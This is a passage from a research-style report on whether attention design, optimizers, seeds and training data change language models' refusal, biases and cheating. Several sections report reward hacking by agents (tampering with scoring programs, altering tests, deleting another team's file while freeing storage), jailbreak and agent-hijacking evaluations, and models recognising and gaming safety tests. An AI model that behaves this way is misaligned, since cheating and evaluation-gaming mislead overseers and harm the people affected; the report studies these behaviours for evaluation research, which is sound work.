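GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) divides the whole answer's probability by its earlier probability, then takes the nth root, where n is the number of tokens in the answer. If one token in a 1,000-token answer doubles in probability and the rest stay the same, the ratio is 2^(1/1000), or about 1.0007. A single rare word therefore matters much less than in GRPO, although GSPO also sets much narrower limits on this ratio. GSPO suits mixture-of-experts models, in which a small update can send a token to different experts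 and abruptly change its probability.

Kimi K2's rule has no cutoff. For each answer, it minimizes

(R − average reward − τ · ln(new probability / old probability))²

The constant τ controls how far the model may move. If τ is 0.5 and an answer's reward is 0.5 above average, the expression is zero when the answer has become e (about 2.7) times as likely. Beyond that point, the penalty pushes the probability back down.

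#### Averaging over long answers

The rules also differ in how they average over tokens. The original GRPO averages within each answer first, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer. Each token of a long wrong answer therefore gets a weaker penalty, which could encourage a model to ramble when it is wrong. CISPO averages over all the tokens in a group of answers, so every token counts equally.

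#### From scores to behavior

MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO on the same mathematical training data, but it measured how well and how fast the models learned to solve problems, not what habits they learned. M1 failed to develop the habit of self-correction under GRPO, though its hybrid attention may have contributed to that failure.

Judging by the formulas, the choice of rule might affect how quickly a model learns to cheat. Suppose a model is learning to program, and one answer in a hundred passes by altering the tests. If the reward didn't detect the trick, all of these rules would reinforce that answer. The unusual tokens that begin the trick would soon reach GRPO's limit and stop contributing for that batch, but under CISPO they would keep contributing, as "Wait" does, so the trick could spread faster. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same tasks with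 each rule and counting how often they cheat once they earn the same average reward.

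## How large are these effects beside those of chance and of data?

Most of the architecture experiments described so far trained each design only once, so they can't show whether a gap between two designs is larger than the gap between two runs of the same design.

### The spread between repeated runs

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that compared fine-tuning recipes on the assumption that the same recipe would give the same score twice. The team eventually tested this by repeating the training with only the seed changed. The variation between runs was roughly twice the usual error bar for the 1,000-question benchmark, which is about 3.4 points either way and reflects only the chance selection of questions.

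Suppose repeated runs of a design have scores with standard deviation s, and researchers train n runs of each of two designs. Chance alone then gives the difference between the two averages a standard deviation of

s · √(2/n)

If s is 3 points on a test of refusal, single runs of two designs will differ by more than 8 points about one time in 20, even if the designs behave identically. With three runs of each design, the threshold for the difference between their averages falls to about 5 points, and with ten runs it falls below 3. The 13-point gap that Sadi and colleagues found between Pythia and Mamba at 2.8 billion weights would be well above the 8-point threshold if s were 3 on their test. But they had only one run of each model, so s is unknown.

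The size of s depends on the model and the test. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that starting weights and data order can change benchmark accuracy by 2% to 4% in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. If a new architecture scores 2% higher at that size, the difference may be due to chance. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found less variation at 3 billion weights, where three seeds gave average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Results on a particular kind of input can vary more than the average does. On a grammar test, the same three models differed by 1.6 points, and the training method under study looked slightly harmful with one seed and helpful with another.

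Some differences between architectures are much larger than this noise. Allen-Zhu gave every architecture the same small component for mixing neighboring tokens, then trained the models on artificial puzzles that each require one skill. The linear models stored about 40% more knowledge, while transformers could follow chains of reasoning two to four times as long. Both differences are in ability, and none of the puzzles involves anything like a decision to refuse.

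An effect in small models may also disappear in larger ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025) evaluates 465 models on 30 benchmarks and compares the differences between models (the signal) with the fluctuation of scores within a single training run (the noise). A ranking of small models is more likely to hold for large ones when a benchmark has a higher ratio of signal to noise. Researchers who use small models to rank designs by disposition should first check this ratio for their tests of refusal or sycophancy.

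### How runs drift apart and back together

*PolyPythias* (2025) extends the Pythia transformers to ten training runs at each of five sizes, and finds that training is largely stable, with some exceptions. Fehlauer and colleagues took five of the runs at each size, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and compared the next-token probabilities of pairs of runs using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which DeepSeek also used to train its indexer. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical, and 0.08 if one model starts a reply with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time while the other does the reverse. Fehlauer and colleagues prefer it to a correlation, which would be near 1 for two models that have learned only how common each word is, even if one were far more confident than the other.

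The runs go through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, little changes, and every model gives all tokens about the same probability.
2. From step 16 to 256, the runs become much more alike as they all learn which words are common.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, they move apart as they start to use context.
4. After that, they slowly become more alike again.

The loss falls throughout training. In the third phase, the runs therefore get better at predicting text while becoming less like one another.

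Runs of larger models come back together faster in the last phase. Runs of the smallest models barely do, and end training about as far apart as they began. Runs agree well on common words and on function words such as "the", but vary more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they end up further apart than before training. An average over ordinary text therefore probably makes two runs look more alike than they would be on unusual requests.

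If the trend with size continued, two runs of a model as large as Kimi K3 would make very similar predictions, and researchers could detect a smaller effect of architecture. But K3 has nearly 7,000 times as many weights as the largest model in the study, and none of the study's models had post-training.

### Which requests a model fails to refuse

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared the effects of chance and data in models trained to refuse. They started from 75 base models with a billion weights each, made using three pretraining seeds for each of 25 pretraining data recipes. They gave every base model the same safety post-training twice, with two different seeds, to get 150 models.

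The researchers estimated how often each model failed to refuse each request, then correlated these rates between pairs of models and corrected the correlations for sampling noise. The last column of the table is an illustration added in this report.

| What two models share | Correlation | Chance that both fail, in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 4.9% |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 | 4.2% |
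| Neither | 0.779 | 4.1% |

In the illustration, each model fails 10% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between requests. The chance that both fail on a random request is then 0.1² + r · 0.2², where r is the correlation between the two models' failure rates. If r were zero, both would fail only 1% of the time. A second pretraining run reduces joint failures by about a seventh, and also changing the data makes little further difference. All 150 models had the same safety training, which may explain why even models with different pretraining data fail on similar requests.

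#### Pattern and rate

These correlations measure how similarly two models' failures are distributed across requests, not how often the models fail. Suppose one model fails on three requests 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and another fails on them 20%, 40% and 60% of the time. The correlation is exactly 1, although the second model fails twice as often. Two models can also fail equally often but on entirely different requests.

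Pretraining data influenced the failure rate more than the pattern. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in the models' average failure rates to the data recipe, 32% to differences between base models with the same recipe, and 19% to the post-training seed. The 95% intervals are wide (12–70%, 16–59% and 11–37%, respectively), so the ranking of the three is uncertain.

Developers who want a model that fails less often should therefore pay attention to its pretraining data. For those who want a second model to catch the first one's failures, most of the available benefit in this study came from a separate pretraining run.

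#### Why matching the seed isn't enough

When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with its original seed, the resulting models correlated at only 0.844, slightly more than models from different seeds. Chips that work in parallel can add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences can grow during training. Matching the data order, as Michaelov and colleagues did, therefore doesn't remove the variation between runs.

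All 150 models use the same Llama-type transformer architecture, so the study can't show how much a different architecture would change the pattern, but it does provide a baseline for comparison. A model with linear attention needs its own pretraining run, so it would differ from a transformer even if the type of attention had no effect. A correlation of 0.8 between the two would be no lower than expected from two runs of the same transformer, while 0.6 would suggest that the design matters. No similar comparison is possible yet for optimizers, because the experiments on them didn't measure refusals.

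### Biases that survive a change of instruction data

Chang and colleagues kept the post-training data the same for all their models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped these data between models to find the source of cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice. One such bias is the framing effect, as when a model prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

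The researchers tested 32 biases. For anchoring, they asked the model in separate prompts how much to allocate for some purpose, with and without first asking whether the amount should be more than 74%. The model's bias score is the difference between its answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

The researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two instruction datasets, one normally used with each model. They trained each model on each dataset with three seeds, producing 12 models. Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared an instruction dataset, which suggests that the biases did not come mainly from the instruction data.

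Itzhak and colleagues measured this with several scores, including the silhouette score. For each model, it compares the average distance a to the rest of its group with the average distance b to the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for arbitrary ones. Grouping the models by base model gave an average of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but at 0.104 its groups were still far from distinct.

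The pattern was clearer for some individual biases, such as the certainty effect, an excessive preference for a sure outcome over a gamble. After fine-tuning on their own datasets, OLMo scored −0.13 on this bias and T5 scored +0.17. When the datasets were swapped, most of the models still scored in the same direction as their base model.

The choice of seed also affected the biases. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on the knowledge test MMLU, and some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Even averaged over three seeds, the biases correlated only moderately with those of the original fine-tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. This may be partly because the researchers used adapters, and a reduced dataset for T5, to save computation.

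#### What "pretraining" includes

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training objective as well as pretraining text. OLMo is an ordinary text-predicting transformer, while T5 reads the prompt with one stack of layers and writes the answer with another. The experiment therefore can't show which part of pretraining produced the biases.

Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. These two models are much closer in architecture, so separate groups can form without a large architectural difference. But each base model came from a single pretraining run, and the refusal results suggest that models from two runs of the same design on the same text might also form separate groups. Researchers could test this by repeating the dataset swap with several base models from the same recipe.

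### The last stretch of pretraining

A small change to the data can affect how a model responds to later training, even when ordinary tests don't detect a difference. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a billion-weight model that was partway through training, after about 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies of it on another 500 million tokens each, about 1% of that amount. Each copy got a different kind of text: general web text, filtered web text, mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about norms, or text about safety that included critiques of unsafe answers.

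All six copies then went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusal. Afterward, they scored within about a point of one another on refusal, following instructions and general ability. The researchers then applied preference training aimed at helpfulness, which reduced refusals in every copy, but by different amounts. Refusal fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and by 24.0 in the safety-text copy.

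| Later training | Refusal lost after web text | Refusal lost after safety text |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning on arithmetic | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |

The arithmetic task was unrelated to safety. Both copies learned it equally well, so the difference in refusal doesn't come from one learning more than the other.

The order of the training text also mattered. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues trained two copies on the same filtered web text and safety text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, refusal fell by about 21 points during preference training in the copy trained on the safety text last, compared with about 36 points in the copy trained on it first. This difference is direct evidence of path dependence.

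The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, so the refusals it kept were less selective than these results might suggest. A classifier for harmful content found little difference between the two copies' answers.

The preference-training gap of 8.2 points is large compared with its standard deviation of 0.9 points across three seeds. But those seeds varied only the training after pretraining, and repeating the final stretch of pretraining might have added more variation.

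#### How far the effect extends

The effect shrank when the final stretch was a smaller share of training. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens after 504 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the total, the gap fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, with a standard deviation of 4.5. (The 9.1 differs from the earlier 8.2 because it includes test questions that overlapped with the safety text.) At 4 trillion tokens, the gap was 0.5 points.

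DeepSeek and Zhipu added sparse attention through further training, which complicates comparisons of their models before and after. If the text also changed during that training, its effect could be mistaken for an effect of sparse attention. Zhipu used so little text that the text's effect would probably be small. DeepSeek used far more, so its choice of text may matter more.

### Agreement between released models

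Experiments on small models can control what differs, but they leave out most of the models people use. Kim and colleagues instead compared the answers of 349 released models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. They then fitted a linear regression to the agreement on wrong answers in all 60,726 pairs of models. Its main terms are

agreement ≈ 0.398 + 0.076 · (same architecture) + 0.066 · (same company) + 0.014a₁ + 0.013a₂ + 0.023a₁a₂

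The architecture and company terms are each 1 if the two models share that attribute and 0 otherwise. Each a is a model's accuracy, in standard deviations above the average. The full regression also includes model size, model generation and whether each model is a mixture of experts.

Two average models from different companies and with different architectures would give the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 12.7% by chance. A shared architecture raises the 40% to 47%. If both models are two standard deviations more accurate than average, the formula gives 54% even when their architectures and companies differ.

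#### What "architecture" means in the regression

The regression's architecture labels come from Hugging Face, which hosts the models. A label such as "Qwen2ForCausalLM" names the code that loads a model. Many models with the same label are fine-tuned versions of one base model, or merges that combine the weights of several versions. They often share weights, and therefore pretraining data and a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues found a much higher correlation between models from the same run than between models that shared only data. Much of the 0.076 may therefore come from shared ancestry.

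The labels are imprecise in other ways too. Falcon3-10B and an early DeepSeek model are labelled Llama, although Meta trained neither. Two fine-tuned versions of Microsoft's Phi-3-medium are labelled Mistral, while Microsoft's own version is labelled Phi-3. Models with different labels can also have very similar architectures, since Llama, Mistral and Qwen2 are all transformers with only modest differences. The 0.076 therefore reflects model families more than architectures, and is weak evidence of how a change from full to linear attention would affect errors.

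The terms for mixtures of experts are close to zero, at 0.001 and 0.005, and not statistically significant. But they describe each model separately, so they can't show whether two mixtures of experts agree with each other more than either agrees with a dense model. The precision of the other estimates is also doubtful, because the regression seems to treat all 60,726 pairs as independent even though each model appears in 348 of them.

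*TokenPrint* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to separate the effects of shared weights from those of shared data. It scores how similar two models are on the tokens their vocabularies share. Pairs trained on identical data averaged 0.349, pairs of a fine-tuned model and its base averaged 0.332, and unrelated pairs averaged 0.166. The fine-tuned group had only three pairs, and the score doesn't measure behavior. Still, shared weights or shared data could make members of a model family look alike without any effect of architecture.

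#### Do models from one family fail together more often?

Other studies disagree about how much family matters. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compares 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between their results averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families. This correlation is the r in the formula for joint failure at the start of the report. At these correlations, two models that each fail on 5% of questions would both fail on 3.4% if they came from the same family and 2.8% if they didn't. Independent models would both fail on 0.25%, so choosing a different family gives only a small part of the protection that independence would.

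*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds no clear difference between families in how models estimate unknown quantities. Two models' errors correlated at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 with measures that limit the influence of extreme questions. Shared training text, the questions themselves and mistakes in the answer key could all contribute to this correlation. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so mistakes in the key aren't the main cause.

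Accurate models may agree more in Kim and colleagues' data partly because of which questions they still get wrong. Strong models answer most easy questions correctly, and their remaining errors may be on questions where one wrong answer is especially plausible. If so, higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the models' internal workings are becoming more alike.

#### What this means for using a second model

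Models that make the same errors, whatever the cause, are worse judges of each other. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Models from the judge's own company or architecture group were often overrated by more.

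They also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms used language models to rank applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% would get none. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

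Limiting the firms to one company's models raised the figure only somewhat compared with letting them choose from all the models. Most of the benefit came from the firms not all using the same model, and less came from using models by different developers.

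## What do the released Chinese models show?

Most released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of architecture, but two pairs of Chinese models come close to a controlled comparison. DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model and changed little else. Moonshot trained a hybrid model and a full-attention model on the same 1.4 trillion tokens.

### DeepSeek before and after sparse attention

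According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the only architectural difference between V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp is DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which lets each token attend to at most 2,048 earlier tokens. DeepSeek also aligned the two models' training configurations to measure the effect of sparse attention, according to its model card for V3.2-Exp.

The match is close but not exact. DeepSeek started V3.2-Exp from Terminus's base model and trained it on another 944 billion tokens, drawn from the same mix of texts it had used to extend Terminus to long contexts. Terminus didn't get this extra training. A stricter test would have compared V3.2-Exp with a second copy of Terminus trained on the same 944 billion tokens with full attention.

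DeepSeek used the same post-training strategy for both models but may not have trained them on the same examples. It first trained specialist models from the new base model, as it later did for V4, then used them to generate examples for the final model. Specialists with sparse attention may generate slightly different examples from specialists with full attention. In reinforcement learning, each model also learns from its own answers. A small difference between the two base models could therefore grow during post-training.

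DeepSeek published these scores. The last six tests let the model use tools such as web search.

| Test | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 80.7 | 79.9 | −0.8 |
| Expert questions in many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) | 21.7 | 19.8 | −1.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 74.9 | 74.1 | −0.8 |
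| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 88.4 | 89.3 | +0.9 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT 2025) | 86.1 | 83.6 | −2.5 |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 2046 | 2121 | +75 |
| Code editing (Aider-Polyglot) | 76.1 | 74.5 | −1.6 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 38.5 | 40.1 | +1.6 |
| Web research in Chinese (BrowseComp-zh) | 45.0 | 47.9 | +2.9 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 96.8 | 97.1 | +0.3 |
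| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 68.4 | 67.8 | −0.6 |
| Fixing bugs in several languages (SWE-bench Multilingual) | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-bench) | 36.7 | 37.7 | +1.0 |

V3.2-Exp scored higher on seven tests and lower on six. It scored higher on five of the six tests with tools but only two of the eight without, though chance could produce that split with so few tests. The largest drop, on HMMT, amounts to less than one problem in a contest of 30.

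V3.2-Exp did better than Terminus in the independent long-text tests DeepSeek cites, even though sparse attention should do the most harm on long texts. It scored four points higher on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and also scored higher on Fiction.liveBench, a set of questions about long stories. The additional long-context training may have helped.

All of these tests measure abilities. DeepSeek's closest measure of behavior is Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The two models had closely matched ratings on November 10, 2025, but a rating averages over many kinds of request, so models that behave differently can get similar ratings. For example, one model could lose as many votes by refusing too often as the other loses by flattering users.

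#### An error that could pass for an effect of design

In November 2025, DeepSeek corrected an error in its demonstration code for V3.2-Exp. The indexer and the main attention use different arrangements of the numbers that encode position, and the code had given the indexer the wrong one. DeepSeek warned that this could have made the model perform worse.

Anyone who compared the two models with the faulty code might have attributed differences caused by the software error to sparse attention. Researchers should therefore reproduce the published ability scores before comparing behavior, to check that the software runs each model correctly.

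#### A behavioral test that is already possible

DeepSeek's later releases could serve as controls for a behavioral test. V3.2 has the same architecture as V3.2-Exp but had more post-training. V3.2-Speciale also has this architecture, but DeepSeek used only reasoning data in its reinforcement learning. If Terminus and V3.2-Exp refused the same requests while V3.2 and Speciale refused different ones, that would suggest post-training matters more than sparse attention.

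Researchers could also run V3.2-Exp with the selection limit raised until every token attends to all earlier ones. The weights would stay the same, so any change in behavior would come from including the text that DSA normally skips. But the model doesn't normally attend to every earlier token, so a small change might only reflect the unfamiliar conditions.

### Kimi Linear and its full-attention twin

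*Kimi Linear* (Zhang et al.) compares three models trained with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens. One uses MLA in every layer, the second is Kimi Linear, and the third is a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet in place of KDA.

| Test | Full attention (MLA) | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text (MMLU-Pro) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| Long text (RULER, 128,000 tokens) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |

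Kimi Linear scored about four points higher than full attention on short text and three points higher on long text. Zhang and colleagues report that it also did better in reinforcement learning.

The two hybrids differ from each other about as much as Kimi Linear differs from full attention. The kind of linear attention may therefore matter as much as whether a model uses it, so a label such as "hybrid" is little help in predicting how a model will perform.

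Besides using linear attention, Kimi Linear omits RoPE, as K3 does. A version with RoPE did about as well on short text but worse on long text, so part of Kimi Linear's long-text advantage may come from how it handles position.

#### A small sign of a different inductive bias

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of KDA layers. They trained each model with the same amount of computation and the same settings, then measured its perplexity (lower is better) on the training text and on high-quality text with a very different mix of content.

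| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Training text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

The model with 15 KDA layers per full-attention layer fits the training text better than the full-attention model but does worse on the other text. The models with ratios of 3 and 7 fit the training text equally well but differ on the other text. These results suggest that training loss alone doesn't determine how a model generalizes.

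But the differences are only about 1% and come from single runs, so chance could explain them. The identical settings may also have suited some designs better than others. Even if the differences are real, they fit Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that architecture hardly changes the relation between losses on different texts.

Kimi Linear's released weights make it possible to test the model's behavior, but a matched test would also need the full-attention twin.

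### How often released models cheat

Tests of behavior usually compare models that differ in many ways. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models cheat while working as agents on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

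| Model or group | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) from Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, were among the worst for cheating, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

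Nvidia and Moonshot have released hybrids that carry a fixed-size state in many of their layers. The two models that cheated most are closed and their designs are unpublished, so outsiders can't attribute their cheating to that design. Cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which covers the entire range of the open-weight models. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A developer's name is therefore a poor guide to how often its models cheat, though outsiders don't know whether either company changed its architecture between these releases.

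The models' ranking also depends on which behavior is tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases. If an architecture made models safer in general, those models should do well on both this test and the cheating test, but a low rate of cheating doesn't guarantee resistance to hidden instructions.

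The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so a gap of a few points between two leading models may be due to chance. The gap between Opus 5.5 and the open-weight models is too large to be due to chance.

### Refusal and hijacking in Chinese models

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), directly compares the Chinese models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. It also covers several American models.

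CAISI tested the models for agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection that uses emails, calendar events and documents. It tried 31 public attacks and used the most effective one for each model and situation. None of the 31 hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models.

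GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions about biology less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones. It refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking. But when CAISI had it build software exploits step by step as an agent, it refused none of the ten tasks. A model's refusals in conversation therefore may not predict whether it will refuse as an agent.

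#### Behavior doesn't follow the attention type

CAISI found GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than both DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. This suggests that sparse attention doesn't determine resistance, because GLM-5.2 and V4 should then have stood out together from K2.6. V4 uses compressed and sparse attention, and GLM-5.2 probably uses DSA, since GLM-5 and GLM-5.3, released before and after it, both do. K2.6 presumably keeps K2's full attention over the MLA cache.

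Architecture could still have an effect, because V4 compresses earlier text and GLM-5.2 probably doesn't. But the models also differ in pretraining text, post-training, size and release date, and three Chinese models are too few to separate that many possible causes.

An older evaluation allows a looser comparison between developers with similar designs. In 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's V3.1, R1 and R1-0528, which all have V3's architecture. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than frontier American ones. DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with harmful requests in 95% to 100% of tests using public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. American models did so in 5% to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

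GLM-5.2 is closer in design to V3.1 than most American open models are, since it probably shares V3.1's MLA. Yet CAISI found it moderately robust to public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The evaluations of the two models were about nine months apart and may have used different requests and jailbreaks, but sharing much of DeepSeek's architecture doesn't seem to have given GLM-5.2 V3.1's weakness to jailbreaks.

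#### What counts as the model

CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra safeguards, including separate programs that screen requests in some areas. It ran the Chinese models without such safeguards, as a customer would on its own computers. The results show how much protection each product gives in normal use, but not how much of the American advantage comes from the models themselves. Comparisons among the Chinese models don't have this problem.

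### The same design with different training

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and base model but different post-training. Blockchain.News' *Reinforcement Learning Drives Cheating 23x, Benchmark Finds* describes a test that deliberately included shortcuts, such as grading scripts the model could alter. V3 exploited them in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

The article attributes the increase to reinforcement learning, but the two models also differ in fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from V3's base model, without first fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. The released V3 had both fine-tuning and some reinforcement learning. R1-Zero might cheat more because of its much heavier reinforcement learning, the lack of fine-tuning, or both. The 13-point difference arose without any change in architecture.

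When models in the same test cheated, they explained the shortcut in their written reasoning 72% of the time. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) attributes the same figure to a study by Thaman, which suggests that models often treat cheating as a legitimate way to solve a problem. Models with different designs could cheat equally often but differ in how openly they discuss it, so a test should record both.

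Refusal also varies between versions of a single design. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tests versions of Olmo 3 7B on AILuminate, a set of harmful requests:

| Version | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 35.4% |
| Chat version after its first stage of post-training | 4.8% |
| Reasoning version after its first stage of post-training | 13.8% |
| Final chat version | 9.8% |
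| Final reasoning version | 15.3% |

The final chat version gives unsafe answers about twice as often as the model did after its first stage. A comparison of two architectures could favor either one, depending on which versions a researcher chose.

Differences in release date also complicate comparisons because newer models may recognize that they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. In one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. If a newer model behaves better only because it recognizes the test, researchers comparing it with an older model could mistake this for a real improvement caused by its new attention design.

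### The missing experiment

To separate these causes, researchers could train models on the same text and give them the same post-training. They would train each of two architectures, such as full attention and a KDA hybrid, with each of two optimizers, AdamW and Muon. Each of the four combinations would need several pretraining runs with different seeds.

Crossing the two factors also shows whether the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average refusal rates for a set of borderline requests are:

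| Architecture | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 70% | 66% |
| Hybrid | 68% | 58% |

The hybrid refuses five points less often than full attention, averaged over both optimizers. But switching from AdamW to Muon lowers refusals by four points with full attention and by ten with the hybrid, so the optimizer's effect depends on the architecture. A study that used only AdamW would find a two-point gap between the architectures.

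#### How many runs it would take

Let s be the standard deviation between runs of the same combination, and n the number of runs of each. The difference between the two architecture averages then has a standard deviation of

s / √n

because each average covers 2n runs. The difference between Muon's effects in the two architectures is noisier, with a standard deviation of

2s / √n

If s is 3 points and n is 5, chance alone would produce an architecture gap of more than 2.6 points about one time in 20. The corresponding threshold for the difference between Muon's effects is 5.3 points. In the invented example, the five-point architecture gap and the six-point difference between Muon's effects both exceed their thresholds.

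Running each combination five times would take 20 pretraining runs. If each run trained a model with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens, all 20 together would need about 0.4% of the computation that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Chang and colleagues have already trained 75 base models of this size and taught them to refuse, so the experiment is feasible. The result might not hold for much larger models, but it would show whether the effect exists.

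#### Keeping the post-training equal

Using the same post-training recipe for two architectures may favor one of them. When Merrill and colleagues applied Olmo 3's post-training to Olmo Hybrid, the hybrid did better than Olmo 3 on knowledge tasks but worse on long reasoning problems. They expect adapting the post-training data to the hybrid would help. Early results also depended on the software that generated the answers.

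Researchers should therefore tune the learning rate for each combination but keep the examples the same. They should first fine-tune every model on a fixed set of answers, because with reinforcement learning each model would learn from different text. They could then test the models, add reinforcement learning with the same tasks and rewards, and test them again. A gap that appeared only after reinforcement learning would suggest that the architecture changed what the models practiced rather than what they learned from the original text.

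The optimizer needs similar care because switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning can increase forgetting. One solution is to fine-tune a copy of each base model with each optimizer, which doubles the number of fine-tuning runs but adds no pretraining.

#### What to measure

The tests should cover several dispositions in both conversation and agent work, since GLM-5.2 refused malicious requests in one but not the other. They could measure whether the model refuses borderline requests, gives way when a user wrongly disagrees, accepts false claims in a document, and cheats when a task allows a shortcut. Researchers would also need to check that the model has the abilities each test requires, such as finding the relevant line in a document.

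Each test should have a short version of a few sentences and a long version in which an instruction appears thousands of tokens before the request it governs. If two models with different architectures behaved differently only in the long version, the likely cause would be how they process distant text. If they also differed in the short version, the cause would more likely be what they learned in training.

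Researchers would then compare both how often the models fail and which requests they fail on.
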